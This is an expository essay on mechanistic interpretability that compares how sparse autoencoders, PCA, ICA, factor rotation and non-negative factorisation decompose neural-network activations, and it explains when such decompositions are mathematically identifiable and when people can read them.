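# Judging Interpretability Decompositions: Mathematical Identifiability and Human Legibility

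## What a decomposition is and the two standards for judging it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which quantities a trained neural network computes between input and output, and how those quantities produce its behaviour. The field exists because developers design a training procedure that sets the network's parameters, so nobody writes down what the individual parts are for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) compares the task to reverse engineering a machine or software. The investigator takes the network apart into simpler pieces, proposes what each piece does, and then tests the proposals.

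A decomposition writes a network's internal activity, or its parameters, as a sum of simpler parts. A network's parts are not marked in advance, and the same activity can be divided in many ways. The later steps of an analysis can only be as good as the decomposition they start from. Researchers judge decompositions by two standards. The mathematical standard is identifiability, which means that the data and the stated assumptions allow only one decomposition. The other is legibility, and a part is legible if someone who looks at it can say what it responds to.

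### From neurons to directions

A neural network processes its input in layers. For each input (in a language model, each word or word fragment), a layer produces a list of numbers called the activation vector. The list has one entry per neuron, so the obvious decomposition treats each neuron as a part. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal case, in which this would be enough: a neuron fires strongly on the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things when a researcher changes its value.

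Many neurons, however, are polysemantic, meaning they fire for several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, code fragments and proper names, depending on the context, so a label for it would have to be a list.

One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions in the space of activation vectors. For now, a feature is anything the layer represents. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) presents the hypothesis as a pigeonhole argument, in which not every feature can have its own neuron if there are more features than neurons. The standard examples come from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained very small networks on artificial data. In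 one set-up, the network has to fit five features into two dimensions.

To see how this can work, suppose the five directions have length one and are spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. A feature's reading is the projection of the activation vector onto its direction. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the reading is 1 on its own direction, 0.31 on the two neighbouring directions, and −0.81 on the other two. The unwanted readings are called interference. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero removes the interference, but also shrinks the true reading to 0.69. This method fails when features 1 and 3 are both active with strength 1. Direction 2 lies between them and gets 0.31 from each, for a reading of 0.62, while directions 1 and 3 partly cancel, leaving each with a reading of only 0.19. After the same subtraction, the result is positive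 for feature 2, which is absent, and zero for features 1 and 3, which are present.

So the scheme depends on sparsity. Most features must be inactive on any one input to keep bad coincidences rare. Even if at most three of a thousand features can be active at once, about 167 million combinations are still possible.

A neuron can also be polysemantic when the layer has enough room for every feature. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a rotation is sufficient. Suppose a layer has as many dimensions as features and gives the features perpendicular directions. If those directions are tilted relative to the neuron axes, each neuron still responds to a mixture of features. Finding polysemantic neurons therefore does not establish superposition, though in either case the remedy is to look for directions rather than single neurons.

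That remedy depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that activation vectors are sums of directions, each representing one feature. Sharkey and colleagues split the hypothesis into two claims: the vectors of concepts that are present together add, and a concept's vector is longer when the concept is present more intensely. The strong version applies these claims to every concept a network represents, and the weak version only to some. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings, which seems the right degree of commitment for a method that has to start from it.

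### The general form, and the sparse autoencoder

With directions as the parts, most of the methods in use have the same form:

x ≈ Dz

Here x is an activation vector with N entries. The dictionary D is a table of numbers with N rows and K columns, and each column is a direction, or atom. The code z is a list of K coefficients that gives the amount of each atom needed to rebuild x. The dictionary stays the same for all inputs, and the code changes from one input to the next. Strictly, a feature is one atom together with its coefficient on every input, which is the unit a person eventually has to read. Barez and colleagues reserve the word for structures that also correspond to a concept and affect the model's behaviour, so their definition includes properties that an investigator would have to demonstrate.

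A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns D along with a quick rule for computing z. In the design that *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) treats as typical, an encoder subtracts an offset b from the activation vector x and multiplies the result by a learned matrix W, which gives one score per atom. A sparsity rule σ then sets most of the scores to zero, so that z = σ(W(x − b)). The popular TopK rule keeps the k largest scores and discards the rest, while an older alternative penalizes the total size of the coefficients during training. The decoder rebuilds the activation vector as x̂ = Dz + b′, where b′ is another learned offset. Training adjusts W, D and the two offsets to make the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² small over a large collection of activation vectors. The dictionary is normally overcomplete, with more atoms than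 the layer has dimensions. Barez and colleagues report dictionaries of 2 to 16 times the layer's width, and values of k from 32 to 150.

### Why reconstruction cannot choose the parts

Low reconstruction error looks like evidence that a method has found the right parts. By itself it is no such evidence. Take any invertible K × K matrix R, meaning one whose effect a second matrix, R⁻¹, exactly undoes. Then

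Dz = D(RR⁻¹)z = (DR)(R⁻¹z)

The product DR is a different dictionary and R⁻¹z is a different code, but together they give the same reconstruction, and therefore the same error, for every input.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions, and a first dictionary has the atoms (1, 0) for "tennis" and (0, 1) for "French text". A second dictionary keeps (1, 0) but replaces (0, 1) with the sum of the two atoms, (1, 1), which stands for "French text about tennis".

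| Input | x | Code with atoms "tennis" and "French" | Code with atoms "tennis" and "French tennis" |
|---|---|---|---|
| English match report | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| French match report | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| French recipe | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |

Both dictionaries reconstruct all three inputs perfectly. In the second, the "tennis" coefficient is zero for a French match report, and a French recipe is represented as "French tennis" minus "tennis". Most readers will prefer the first dictionary, but its reconstruction error is no lower.

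Overcomplete dictionaries add a further ambiguity, because different codes can produce the same vector even when the dictionary is fixed. The five directions around the circle sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all five coefficients does not change the reconstructed vector.

Reconstruction alone can't decide between the dictionaries, so each method adds its own assumption. An SAE is trained to favor codes with few nonzero entries. This rules out many remixings and, under suitable conditions on the dictionary and the data, all but the trivial ones. In the small example, which dictionary gives codes with fewer nonzero entries depends on the inputs. The French recipe takes one atom in the first dictionary and two in the second, and the French match report takes the reverse. In a collection where French texts are nearly always about tennis, a preference for sparse codes would pick the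 second dictionary.

### Identifiability

A decomposition is identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions allow only one answer, apart from changes that make no difference, such as reordering the atoms or doubling an atom's length while halving its coefficients. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) trace the term's two histories and separate its two meanings. In statistics, a parameter is identifiable if different values predict different data. In econometrics, Koopmans and Reiersøl asked in 1950 whether the observed data could have come from only one structure within a model, which assumes that some structure in the model did produce them.

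A café bill shows the difference. Two colleagues together order one soup and one coffee every day and pay 9 euros. Their bills determine the sum of the two prices but not each price. If they one day ordered two soups and one coffee and paid 15 euros, we could work out that soup costs 6 and coffee costs 3. Without that extra bill, suppose everyone who studies the bills follows the rule of dividing the total equally. They will all report 4.50 for each item, and they will all be wrong about both prices.

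The people dividing the bill have statistical identifiability: independent attempts on the same data give the same answer, true or not. They lack structural identifiability, which requires the answer to be unique and also to equal the true source variables, the hidden quantities that generated the data. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues put the contrast as one between representations that are consistent and representations that are consistently "correct". Their definitions run roughly as follows. Let f and f′ be the functions from input to representation that two independent, fully successful training runs produce, let u be the function that gives the true source variables for each input, and let h be a harmless change. Statistical identifiability up to a tolerance ε means that for every such pair some h gives

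‖f − h∘f′‖ ≤ ε

and structural identifiability means that for every such f some h gives

‖h∘f − u‖ ≤ ε

Whether a decomposition counts as unique depends on which changes are treated as harmless. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues work with three groups of changes: all invertible linear maps; rigid maps such as rotations and reflections; and signed permutations, which only reorder the entries and flip their signs. The first group contains the remixings R of the previous section, so a proof of uniqueness "up to a linear map" does not establish which directions are the parts. A match with the source variables that holds only up to such a map is usually called linear identifiability. Zhou and Klindt (2026) explain in *Complete or Sparse* that after an arbitrary linear mixing, individual neurons almost certainly respond to combinations of the source variables. Interpreting single features therefore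 requires a stricter result. For an SAE, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello require both the dictionary and the codes to agree up to a signed permutation.

The structural property implies the statistical one. If two runs each come within ε of the same truth after reordering and sign changes, they lie within 2ε of each other. The converse is false, as the café example shows. Run-to-run agreement is also easier to check, because a researcher only has to train twice and compare. Checking recovery of the truth requires the source variables, which are available for artificial data and almost never for a language model. Researchers haven't even settled what the truth would consist of for a language model, since Sharkey and colleagues count the lack of a satisfactory definition of "feature" among the field's most significant open questions.

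### Legibility

A feature is legible to the extent that a person shown the evidence for it can say what it responds to and predict its behaviour on new inputs. The evidence is usually a set of inputs on which the feature's coefficient is large. Prediction matters as much as description, because a fluent label may fit the examples shown but fail on new ones. Tests with human participants, and automated versions that use language models, are meant to measure either description or prediction.

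A supermarket could arrange its goods by meal or by barcode number. A shopper who sees muesli, porridge oats and jam on one shelf will recognize breakfast and correctly guess that the honey is there too, although two managers might well disagree about whether it belongs there. Barcode order is unique, so any employee with the list would reproduce it exactly, but a shopper could not work out what comes next by studying a shelf.

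Legibility comes in degrees and depends on the reader. A chemist may see at once what connects a set of passages that look random to everyone else. Legibility also depends on the concepts people already have, such as "tennis" or "plural noun". Barez and colleagues use "concept" more broadly, to mean any reusable unit of information, and allow that a network may have units for which people have no words. Shi and colleagues note that a feature can be easy to describe even if the network does not use it.

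Work on interpretability has often treated the two standards as one. According to Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, most of it has judged identifiability subjectively, by checking whether features match concepts that people recognise, while older research on sparse coding examined only whether a signal has a stable decomposition, without interpreting it. The definitions of identifiability do not involve a human reader, so if identifiable features are also legible, this must be because of the assumptions that make the decomposition unique, or because of how the world and the network happen to be organised.

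There is some reason to hope, and some to doubt, that people can read a decomposition singled out by a set of assumptions. Zhou and Klindt build their theory on the intuition that natural stimuli are sparse and conceptually distinct. If that is right, a method that looks for sparse causes may find the categories people use. But Sharkey and colleagues recall a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform, where a person would simply carry. Researchers understood the network's method only in retrospect, so a correct decomposition would have looked unfamiliar to the people who first examined it.

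## What training and linear methods determine: PCA, ICA and non-negative factorisation

Suppose hidden source variables generate the inputs to a network, and the network turns each input into an activation vector. Both steps can be highly nonlinear. A decomposition of the activations can recover the source variables only if these steps are constrained in some way, and a construction from the 1950s implies that assuming the sources are independent is not enough.

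### Nonlinear mixtures have no unique sources

Independent component analysis (ICA) explains data as a mixture of statistically independent source variables. In the nonlinear version, the mixture can be any smooth, invertible function. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998; journal version 1999) proves that infinitely many solutions always exist in this case. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) traces the core of the argument to a 1952 construction by Darmois.

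Suppose a kiosk owner records each day's temperature and ice-cream sales, which rise together. She replaces the sales figure with its rank among days of the same temperature, so a day that outsold 90 per cent of equally warm days gets 0.9. At every temperature the rank takes all values between 0 and 1 equally often, so temperature and rank are independent, and together they still determine the sales. Their independence doesn't show that they are the true sources, because she could equally have started from the sales and ranked each day's temperature among days with the same sales, or started from some blend of the two. Every starting point gives a pair of independent variables that fully explains the records. Assumptions about the shape of each source's distribution don't help either, because she can transform each variable separately to give it any distribution.

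The same obstacle arises in machine-learning research on disentanglement, the attempt to learn a representation in which each number follows one source variable. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that for any two or more independent source variables, infinitely many invertible functions mix all of them thoroughly without changing their joint distribution. So for every process that could have generated the data, a second process generates the same data from completely mixed variables. A method that uses only the data cannot distinguish the two processes, and a representation that matches the sources of one is entangled with respect to the sources of the other.

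The same team then trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a few noisy numbers and rebuild it. The team used six variants, six settings of each, 50 random seeds and seven sets of simple images. The choice of variant accounted for 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Variant and setting together accounted for 59%, and the random seed for the rest. Runs that differ this much in score cannot have found the same representation, so the variants lacked statistical identifiability too. A setting chosen because it had worked on another data set did at least as well as a randomly chosen one in only 59.3% of comparisons when the scoring method stayed the same.

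Part of the trouble was specific to variational autoencoders. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that these models usually assume Gaussian source variables, which add an ambiguity even when the mixing is linear. The theorem also does not rule out success under stronger assumptions. Locatello and colleagues conclude that a method needs assumptions about both the model and the data, and Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs of uniqueness that use the order of observations in time or an additional observed variable. A classifier's training labels are one such variable.

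### What a trained classifier recovers

Zhou and Klindt's set-up starts with a list z of n source variables. (Here z is the truth that a code would have to match, whereas in the general form x ≈ Dz it was the code.) A fixed, continuous and invertible function g turns z into an input, such as an image. The network's encoder f turns the input into an activation vector with m entries, and h(z) = f(g(z)) denotes the two steps together. A matrix U, with one row per class, turns the activation vector into one score per class. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

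The main assumption is that the true class probabilities have the same form, softmax(W\*z), for some matrix W\* with one row per class. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so Zhou and Klindt first subtract the average row from W\*. The rank of the result, n′, is the number of independent combinations of source variables on which the label depends.

Their Theorem 4.1 covers networks with enough dimensions, m ≥ n′. Every encoder and readout that together reach the lowest possible cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers, satisfy

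h(z) = Az + ν(z), with UA = W\*

Here A is a fixed m × n matrix of rank n′. The term ν(z) is a part of the activation vector that U maps to zero, so it does not affect the predictions.

The proof is short. The loss reaches its minimum only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, and with m ≥ n′ a network can achieve this. Now take two classes, a and b, and compare the logarithm of their probability ratio in the network and in the truth. The totals in the softmax cancel, which leaves

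(uₐ − u_b)·h(z) = (wₐ − w_b)·z

where uₐ and wₐ are the rows of U and W\* for class a. The right-hand side is linear in z. Every pair of classes supplies one such equation, and together the equations force the part of h(z) that the readout uses to be linear as well. However strongly g bends the source variables, the best classifier has to straighten them out again.

The result is linear identifiability, since the argument does not determine A. If n′ is smaller than n, some combinations of source variables do not affect the label, and the linear part omits them. The loss does not constrain ν(z), which can be nonlinear, so a dictionary fitted to the whole activation vector may use some atoms to represent information that does not affect the classifier's output. The theorem applies only to the layer that feeds the readout, and only to a network that has reached the global minimum.

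Real networks show some signs of linearity. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added an image network's activation vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the network's vector for a picture of both. In ten further examples, the match was better than a baseline (p < 10⁻⁵), but adding raw pixels did not beat the baseline (p ≈ 0.88). A linear h would produce this pattern, though ten examples are weak evidence, and additivity is compatible with every choice of A.

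Klindt and colleagues concede that it is controversial even to assume a process that draws source variables z and turns them into data. They offer a weaker reading, in which z is a set of features that some function can extract from the data, and argue that the same theory applies to these features.

### Too few dimensions

Zhou and Klindt's Theorem 4.2 covers the case m < n′, where the label depends on more combinations of source variables than the layer has dimensions. The best encoder is then generically nonlinear, meaning nonlinear except in special cases. The theorem also requires the source variables to have a continuous, positive density over a region containing points that a linear encoder would send to zero.

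Suppose a linear encoder were the best one. With m < n′, it would send whole lines of source values to the zero vector. The network would predict the same probabilities all along such a line, although the true probabilities change. Zhou and Klindt show that this could be optimal only if all the rows of U were identical. But then the network would assign every class the same probability for every input, and even a weak linear encoder does better than that.

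The experiment testing this prediction used eight source variables, 64 classes and layers of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 dimensions, and compared a linear encoder with a small nonlinear network. Below eight dimensions, the nonlinear encoder came closer to the true probabilities for all three source distributions tested. With eight or ten dimensions, both encoders were nearly perfect.

This is awkward for the linear representation hypothesis, because superposition is supposed to occur when a layer has fewer dimensions than there are source variables. Linear representation and superposition are still compatible if the label depends on no more combinations of the source variables than the layer has dimensions. The encoder can then be linear, and sparsity may allow a dictionary to separate the sources, which is the subject of Zhou and Klindt's fourth theorem. If the label depends on more combinations than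 the layer has dimensions, the linear form is at best an approximation, and Theorem 4.2 does not bound the error.

### One source variable per neuron

In one special case training removes the unknown mixing altogether. Theorem 4.3 requires exact capacity, m = n = n′, so that there is one neuron for each source variable and ν(z) vanishes. Besides the conditions of Theorem 4.1, it assumes the following:

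- The source variables and the activations are never negative.
- Nature picks the class first, with all classes equally likely, and then draws the source variables.
- Within a class, the source variables are independent and follow exponential distributions, whose rates may differ between classes.
- The product of those rates is the same for every class, so the source variables are equally uncertain in each.
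- The total variance of the activations within classes has a fixed value, C.
- Among all the encoders with the lowest loss, training selects the one with the smallest average squared activation, the "energy".

The conclusion is that h(z) = ΛPz, where P reorders the source variables and Λ multiplies each by a positive number, so each neuron carries exactly one source variable.

The energy penalty does this because mixing positive quantities raises the energy. Ignoring the classes for now, let z₁ and z₂ be independent exponential variables with mean 1 and variance 1. If each has its own neuron, the total variance is 2 and the energy, the average of z₁² + z₂², is 4. If one neuron instead carries 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂ and the other 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂, the total variance is still 2, but each neuron has a mean of 1.4 and the energy rises to 2 × (1 + 1.4²) = 5.92. Negative weights could lower the means, but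 they would make some activations negative. In general, the energy equals 2C plus a sum of products of weights that share a neuron. Since no weight is negative, that sum is zero only if each neuron carries at most one variable.

In their experiments, Zhou and Klindt passed five source variables through a fixed nonlinear network and trained a second network to classify the results into 100 classes. They measured the trained network's linear alignment, which is how well a linear map can predict the source variables from the activations, and its axis alignment, which pairs each neuron with one source variable and averages their correlations. An axis alignment of 1 means one variable per neuron. Linear alignment was almost perfect in every configuration, as Theorem 4.1 predicts. Axis alignment emerged only when the sources were exponential and the output layer could not go negative, and even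 then slowly. After a million updates without an energy penalty, three of ten runs had reached 0.90. All ten reached it with a weight decay of 0.03, a standard penalty on large weights that served as a practical substitute for the energy term.

They then broke the assumptions one at a time, starting from a set-up with weight decay.

| Change to the set-up | Axis alignment |
|---|---|
| None | 0.994 |
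| No weight decay | 0.829 |
| Output layer free to go negative | 0.968 |
| Source variables correlated within classes (0.5) | 0.968 |
| Log-normal instead of exponential source variables | 0.668 |
| Unequal uncertainty between classes (spread of 2 nats) | 0.662 |
| The same, with a learned offset for each class score | 0.962 |
| Signs of the source variables flipped with probability 0.1 | 0.770 |
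| Signs of the source variables flipped with probability 0.5 | 0.049 |

The proof depends on non-negative activations, but in practice they hardly mattered, while non-negative source variables mattered a great deal. Zhou and Klindt rightly caution that the table shows what one training procedure finds, not which assumptions are necessary.

I don't expect Theorem 4.3 to describe a language model, partly because it assumes exact capacity, which is the opposite of superposition. The linear result is more general, but it establishes only that activation vectors have the form Az, where A is unknown to the researcher.

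### Four rules for choosing the mixing

Without ν(z), the activation vector is x = Az, which is the general form of a decomposition, with A as the dictionary that gives the true source variables. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) describes the classical methods as linear transformations, in which each component is a weighted sum of the original variables. The methods use different rules to select the weights, and they can give different results even on a small example.

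Take a layer with two neurons and two independent source variables with variance 1. Both are heavy-tailed, meaning that they are usually near zero and occasionally very large. The atom of the first points along the axis of the first neuron, at 0°, and the atom of the second lies at 45°, halfway between the two neurons' axes. As columns of A, the atoms are (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). The covariance matrix of the activations is

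AAᵀ = [[1.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]]

so the first neuron has variance 1.5, the second has variance 0.5, and their covariance is 0.5. The directions that each rule selects are as follows.

| Rule | Directions of the atoms |
|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 22.5° and 112.5° |
| ICA | 0° and 45° |
| Triangular loadings | 18.4° and 90° |
| Varimax rotation of the loadings | 15° and 75° |
| Non-negative factorisation | 0° and anything from 45° to 90° |
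| Non-negative factorisation with atoms among the data points | 0° and 45° |

With suitable lengths and uncorrelated coefficients, the first four pairs of atoms all reproduce the covariance matrix exactly, because (AR)(AR)ᵀ = ARRᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ for any rotation R. Counting unknowns also shows that the covariance matrix cannot determine A, since it contains three independent numbers and A contains four.

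The ambiguity cannot be resolved when the sources are Gaussian. A Gaussian distribution is fully determined by its mean and covariance, and the joint density of independent Gaussian sources with equal variance depends only on the length of the source vector z, so every rotation of the sources fits the data equally well. Hyvärinen and colleagues call this additional ambiguity the factor rotation indeterminacy, and it also affects variational autoencoders.

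#### PCA: variance and perpendicular axes

PCA first selects the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them. In the example, the eigenvalues 1.71 and 0.29 differ, so the axes at 22.5° and 112.5° are unique apart from their signs. If the eigenvalues were equal, the data would vary equally in all directions and PCA could return any perpendicular pair.

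PCA's solution is unique, but its coefficients are scaled versions of the sum and difference of the source variables, not the sources themselves. The coefficient on the first axis is 0.92(z₁ + z₂), and the coefficient on the second is 0.38(z₂ − z₁). More data would not help, because PCA can only return perpendicular atoms and the true ones are 45° apart. PCA recovers the sources when their atoms are perpendicular and their contributions to the variance differ.

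A linear autoencoder determines even less. According to *σ-PCA* (2023), training it to reconstruct its input recovers the subspace spanned by the leading principal components, but the directions it learns within that subspace are arbitrary mixtures of those components. If the dictionary is as large as the layer, the subspace is the entire space, so training determines nothing about the directions.

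#### ICA: independence

ICA can start from the output of PCA. Dividing each principal coefficient by its standard deviation gives 0.71(z₁ + z₂) and 0.71(z₂ − z₁), which are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. Data with these properties are called white. The two new variables are the original sources rotated by 45°, so ICA only has to undo that rotation. The covariance can't be used to find the rotation, because white data stay white under every rotation.

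Requiring independence can identify the original variables where requiring zero correlation cannot. The sum and the difference of two heavy-tailed variables, z₁ and z₂, are uncorrelated but not independent, because when z₁ is very large and z₂ is near zero, as often happens, both are far from zero. ICA usually searches for the least Gaussian directions. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain this rule with the central limit theorem, by which a sum of independent variables is, loosely speaking, closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian directions should be the unmixed ones.

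Excess kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that is zero for a Gaussian, illustrates the rule. Suppose both source variables follow a Laplace distribution, which has excess kurtosis 3. A direction in the white data at angle θ from the first source then has excess kurtosis 3(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ). This is 1.5 at 45°, the direction PCA found, and 3 at 0° and 90°, the directions of the sources. Reversing the whitening puts the atoms back at 0° and 45° in the original data.

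The uniqueness theorem states that if the sources are independent and at most one is Gaussian, any invertible A is determined up to the order, sign and scale of its atoms. To prove this, Hyvärinen and colleagues suppose that two different sets of independent variables explain the same white data and are related by a rotation (and perhaps a reflection). Because the variables are independent, the logarithm of the joint density is a sum of one term per variable in both descriptions. Taking second derivatives turns this into a statement about eigenvectors, in which the eigenvalues are the curvatures of the sources' log-densities. A Gaussian log-density has the same curvature everywhere, whereas the curvature of any other log-density varies. At some point, therefore, all the eigenvalues differ and the eigenvectors are unique. The theorem allows one Gaussian source because its constant curvature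 can differ from all the others, but two Gaussian sources can be rotated into each other.

This assumption rules out the 22.5° answer, but it is a strong one for text. "Tennis" and "French text" are independent only if French texts mention tennis exactly as often as other texts do. If they don't, ICA still returns the least Gaussian directions, but these aren't guaranteed to be the two concepts.

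#### Factor rotation: simple structure

Psychologists met the rotation problem long before ICA, when they explained scores on many tests by a few underlying factors. They record how much each factor contributes to each test in a table of loadings, which corresponds to A here. One remedy is to require a triangular table, in which only the first factor may affect the first observed variable, only the first two may affect the second, and so on. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) traces this remedy to Anderson and Rubin in 1956. It makes the solution unique, but the solution depends on how the researcher numbers the variables. In the example, it gives atoms at 18.4° and 90°. Numbering the neurons in the opposite order gives 45° and 0°, which happen to be the correct angles.

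A more popular approach is to look for "simple structure", a table in which each factor has a few large loadings and many near zero. Kaiser's Varimax method of 1958 rotates the factors until the squared loadings within each column vary as much as possible. In the example, the plain version of Varimax returns 15° and 75°. It pulls each atom towards the axis of one neuron, even though the second source involves both neurons equally. Simple structure is a reasonable assumption if the observed variables were chosen to be meaningful, as psychological tests are. It is much less reasonable for neurons, whose axes may be tilted relative to the features.

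Varimax can also rotate the white coefficients instead of the loadings. It then maximises the variance of their squares, which amounts to maximising kurtosis, so the answer becomes 0° and 45°, as with ICA. Moran and Aragam report that PCA followed by Varimax had no theoretical justification until 2023, when Rohe and Zeng proved that it recovers the factors if their distribution is suitably heavy-tailed. Its success therefore depends more on the distribution of the factors than on the simplicity of the table of loadings.

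Another way to exclude rotations is to assume anchor features, which are observed variables that each depend on only one factor. Moran and Aragam describe a version from Bing and colleagues (2020) that needs at least two anchors per factor, but the researcher doesn't have to know in advance which variables are the anchors.

#### Non-negative factorisation: separability

Non-negative matrix factorisation requires atoms and coefficients with no negative entries, so parts can add but never cancel, and the data must be non-negative too. If the two source variables in the example are never negative, every activation vector lies in the wedge between 0° and 45°.

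Two atoms can rebuild the data with non-negative coefficients whenever the wedge between them contains all the data. The lower atom has to lie at 0°, because anything lower would have a negative entry. The upper atom can lie anywhere from 45° to 90°. At 90° the atoms are the axes of the two neurons, so the decomposition just repeats the activations. The vector (2, 1), for example, is 2 of the first neuron plus 1 of the second. With an upper atom along (1, 1), the same vector is also rebuilt exactly, as 1 of each atom.

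Separability, a condition that Donoho and Stodden introduced, closes the gap. It requires each atom to appear among the data points, up to scale. In the example, the data include points at 45° if the second source is sometimes active while the first is exactly zero. The upper atom must then lie at 45°, since no data point lies beyond it. Moran and Aragam relate separability to anchor features, which are observed variables that each respond to only one factor. Here the guarantee comes instead from inputs that each contain only one source. For text, that would mean, for example, a passage that is in French but has no other feature the layer represents. This seems a lot to ask when a layer represents thousands of features.

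Unlike the ICA theorem, this argument doesn't require the sources to be independent. It doesn't matter how often "tennis" and "French text" occur together, as long as each sometimes occurs alone.

Every case so far has had at most as many sources as dimensions. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that the probabilistic form of dictionary learning differs from ICA only in allowing noise and more components. Having more components than dimensions brings back the ambiguity of overcomplete dictionaries, so even knowing A exactly would not determine z without a further assumption such as sparsity.

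## When sparsity makes a dictionary unique

A layer with more atoms than dimensions poses two problems. The first is to find the code z behind an activation vector x = Dz when the dictionary D is known. The second is to find the dictionary and the codes together from the activation vectors alone. Training an SAE is an attempt to solve the second problem, whose theory builds on compressed sensing, the theory of the first. In both problems, the codes are k-sparse, meaning that at most k of their K coefficients are nonzero.

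### Finding the code for a known dictionary

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, so that some combination of them adds up to zero. If the spark is greater than 2k, no activation vector has two different k-sparse codes. The proof takes three lines:

1. Suppose Dz = Dz′ for two k-sparse codes. Then D(z − z′) = 0.
2. The difference z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero coefficients.
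3. If it had any, 2k or fewer atoms would be dependent, which contradicts the assumption about the spark. So z = z′.

The converse also holds. If some set of 2k or fewer atoms is linearly dependent, a nontrivial combination of them equals zero. Moving half of its terms to the other side of the equation gives two different k-sparse codes for the same vector.

Suppose a dictionary has three atoms in the plane, d₁ = (1, 0) for "tennis", d₂ = (0, 1) for "French text" and d₃ = (1, 1)/√2 for "French text about tennis". Any two of them are independent, but d₁ + d₂ − √2·d₃ = 0, so the spark is 3. One-atom codes are therefore unique, but two-atom codes need not be. For example, the vector (2, 1) equals both 2d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + √2·d₃, and also −d₂ + 2√2·d₃ if negative coefficients are allowed. Each code has two nonzero coefficients, so counting them can't separate the codes. A penalty on the total size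 of the coefficients can, since the first two codes have totals of 3 and 2.41. But minimizing it always selects a code with d₃ for any positive combination of d₁ and d₂, even if d₃ played no part in generating the vector.

Adding dimensions usually raises the spark. Any N + 1 vectors in N dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most N + 1, and almost every dictionary reaches this limit. Codes with up to N/2 active atoms are then unique. But one small set of dependent atoms is enough to lower the spark. A dictionary that contains "tennis", "French text" and an exact combination of the two has a spark of at most 3, even in a layer with 4,000 dimensions.

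Spark also makes no allowance for noise, because two very different codes may produce almost the same activation vector. The restricted isometry property rules this out. A dictionary has the property of order s, with a constant δ below 1, if every s-sparse vector v satisfies

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

So D roughly preserves the length of sparse vectors. Setting s = 2k and v = z − z′ shows that the distance between the activation vectors of two k-sparse codes is at least √(1 − δ) times the distance between the codes. This implies that the spark is above 2k and that a little noise in x can change the code only a little. For the three atoms in the plane, the property of order 2 holds with δ = 0.71, so one-atom codes at distance 1 give activation vectors at least 0.54 apart. If δ is small enough, minimizing the total size of the coefficients finds the sparse code without trying every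 combination of atoms.

For a random dictionary of K atoms with k active at a time, the standard answer is that this takes N ≥ C·k·log(K/k) dimensions for some constant C (Hillar and Sommer, 2011, *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*). With 32 active atoms out of 16,384, k·log(K/k) is about 200, so a layer with a few thousand dimensions would have more than enough unless C is large. However, the directions in a trained network are not random, and verifying either property for a given dictionary is hard. An exhaustive check for k = 32 would cover more than 10¹⁸⁰ sets of 64 atoms.

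The spark has a lower bound that is easy to compute. Suppose s atoms of length one are linearly dependent, and let μ be the largest cosine between any two atoms, ignoring signs. In the combination that sums to zero, the other s − 1 atoms must cancel the atom with the largest coefficient. Each can cancel at most a fraction μ of it, so (s − 1)μ ≥ 1, and the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. This bound is usually too weak to be useful, since a single pair of atoms with a cosine of 0.5 reduces the guarantee to one active atom per input.

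### Finding the dictionary as well

Hillar and Sommer also give conditions under which the dictionary and the codes are identifiable together. Their theorems require the true dictionary to have a spark above 2k, but a rival dictionary only has to have K atoms and rebuild the data exactly from k-sparse codes.

In the simplest case, k = 1, each activation vector is a multiple of one atom. If every atom occurs at least once, the data lie along K different lines, and any dictionary that fits the data needs an atom on each line. A dictionary with only K atoms must therefore consist of the original ones.

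For k = 2, each input lies in the plane spanned by two atoms. A single plane doesn't determine its atoms, because any two non-parallel directions in it span the same plane. But "tennis" occurs with "French text" in some inputs and with "interview" in others, and the two corresponding planes intersect only in the line along the "tennis" atom. The general proof extends this idea to larger k. This approach requires atoms to occur in varied combinations, and it cannot isolate a source that only ever occurs with one other.

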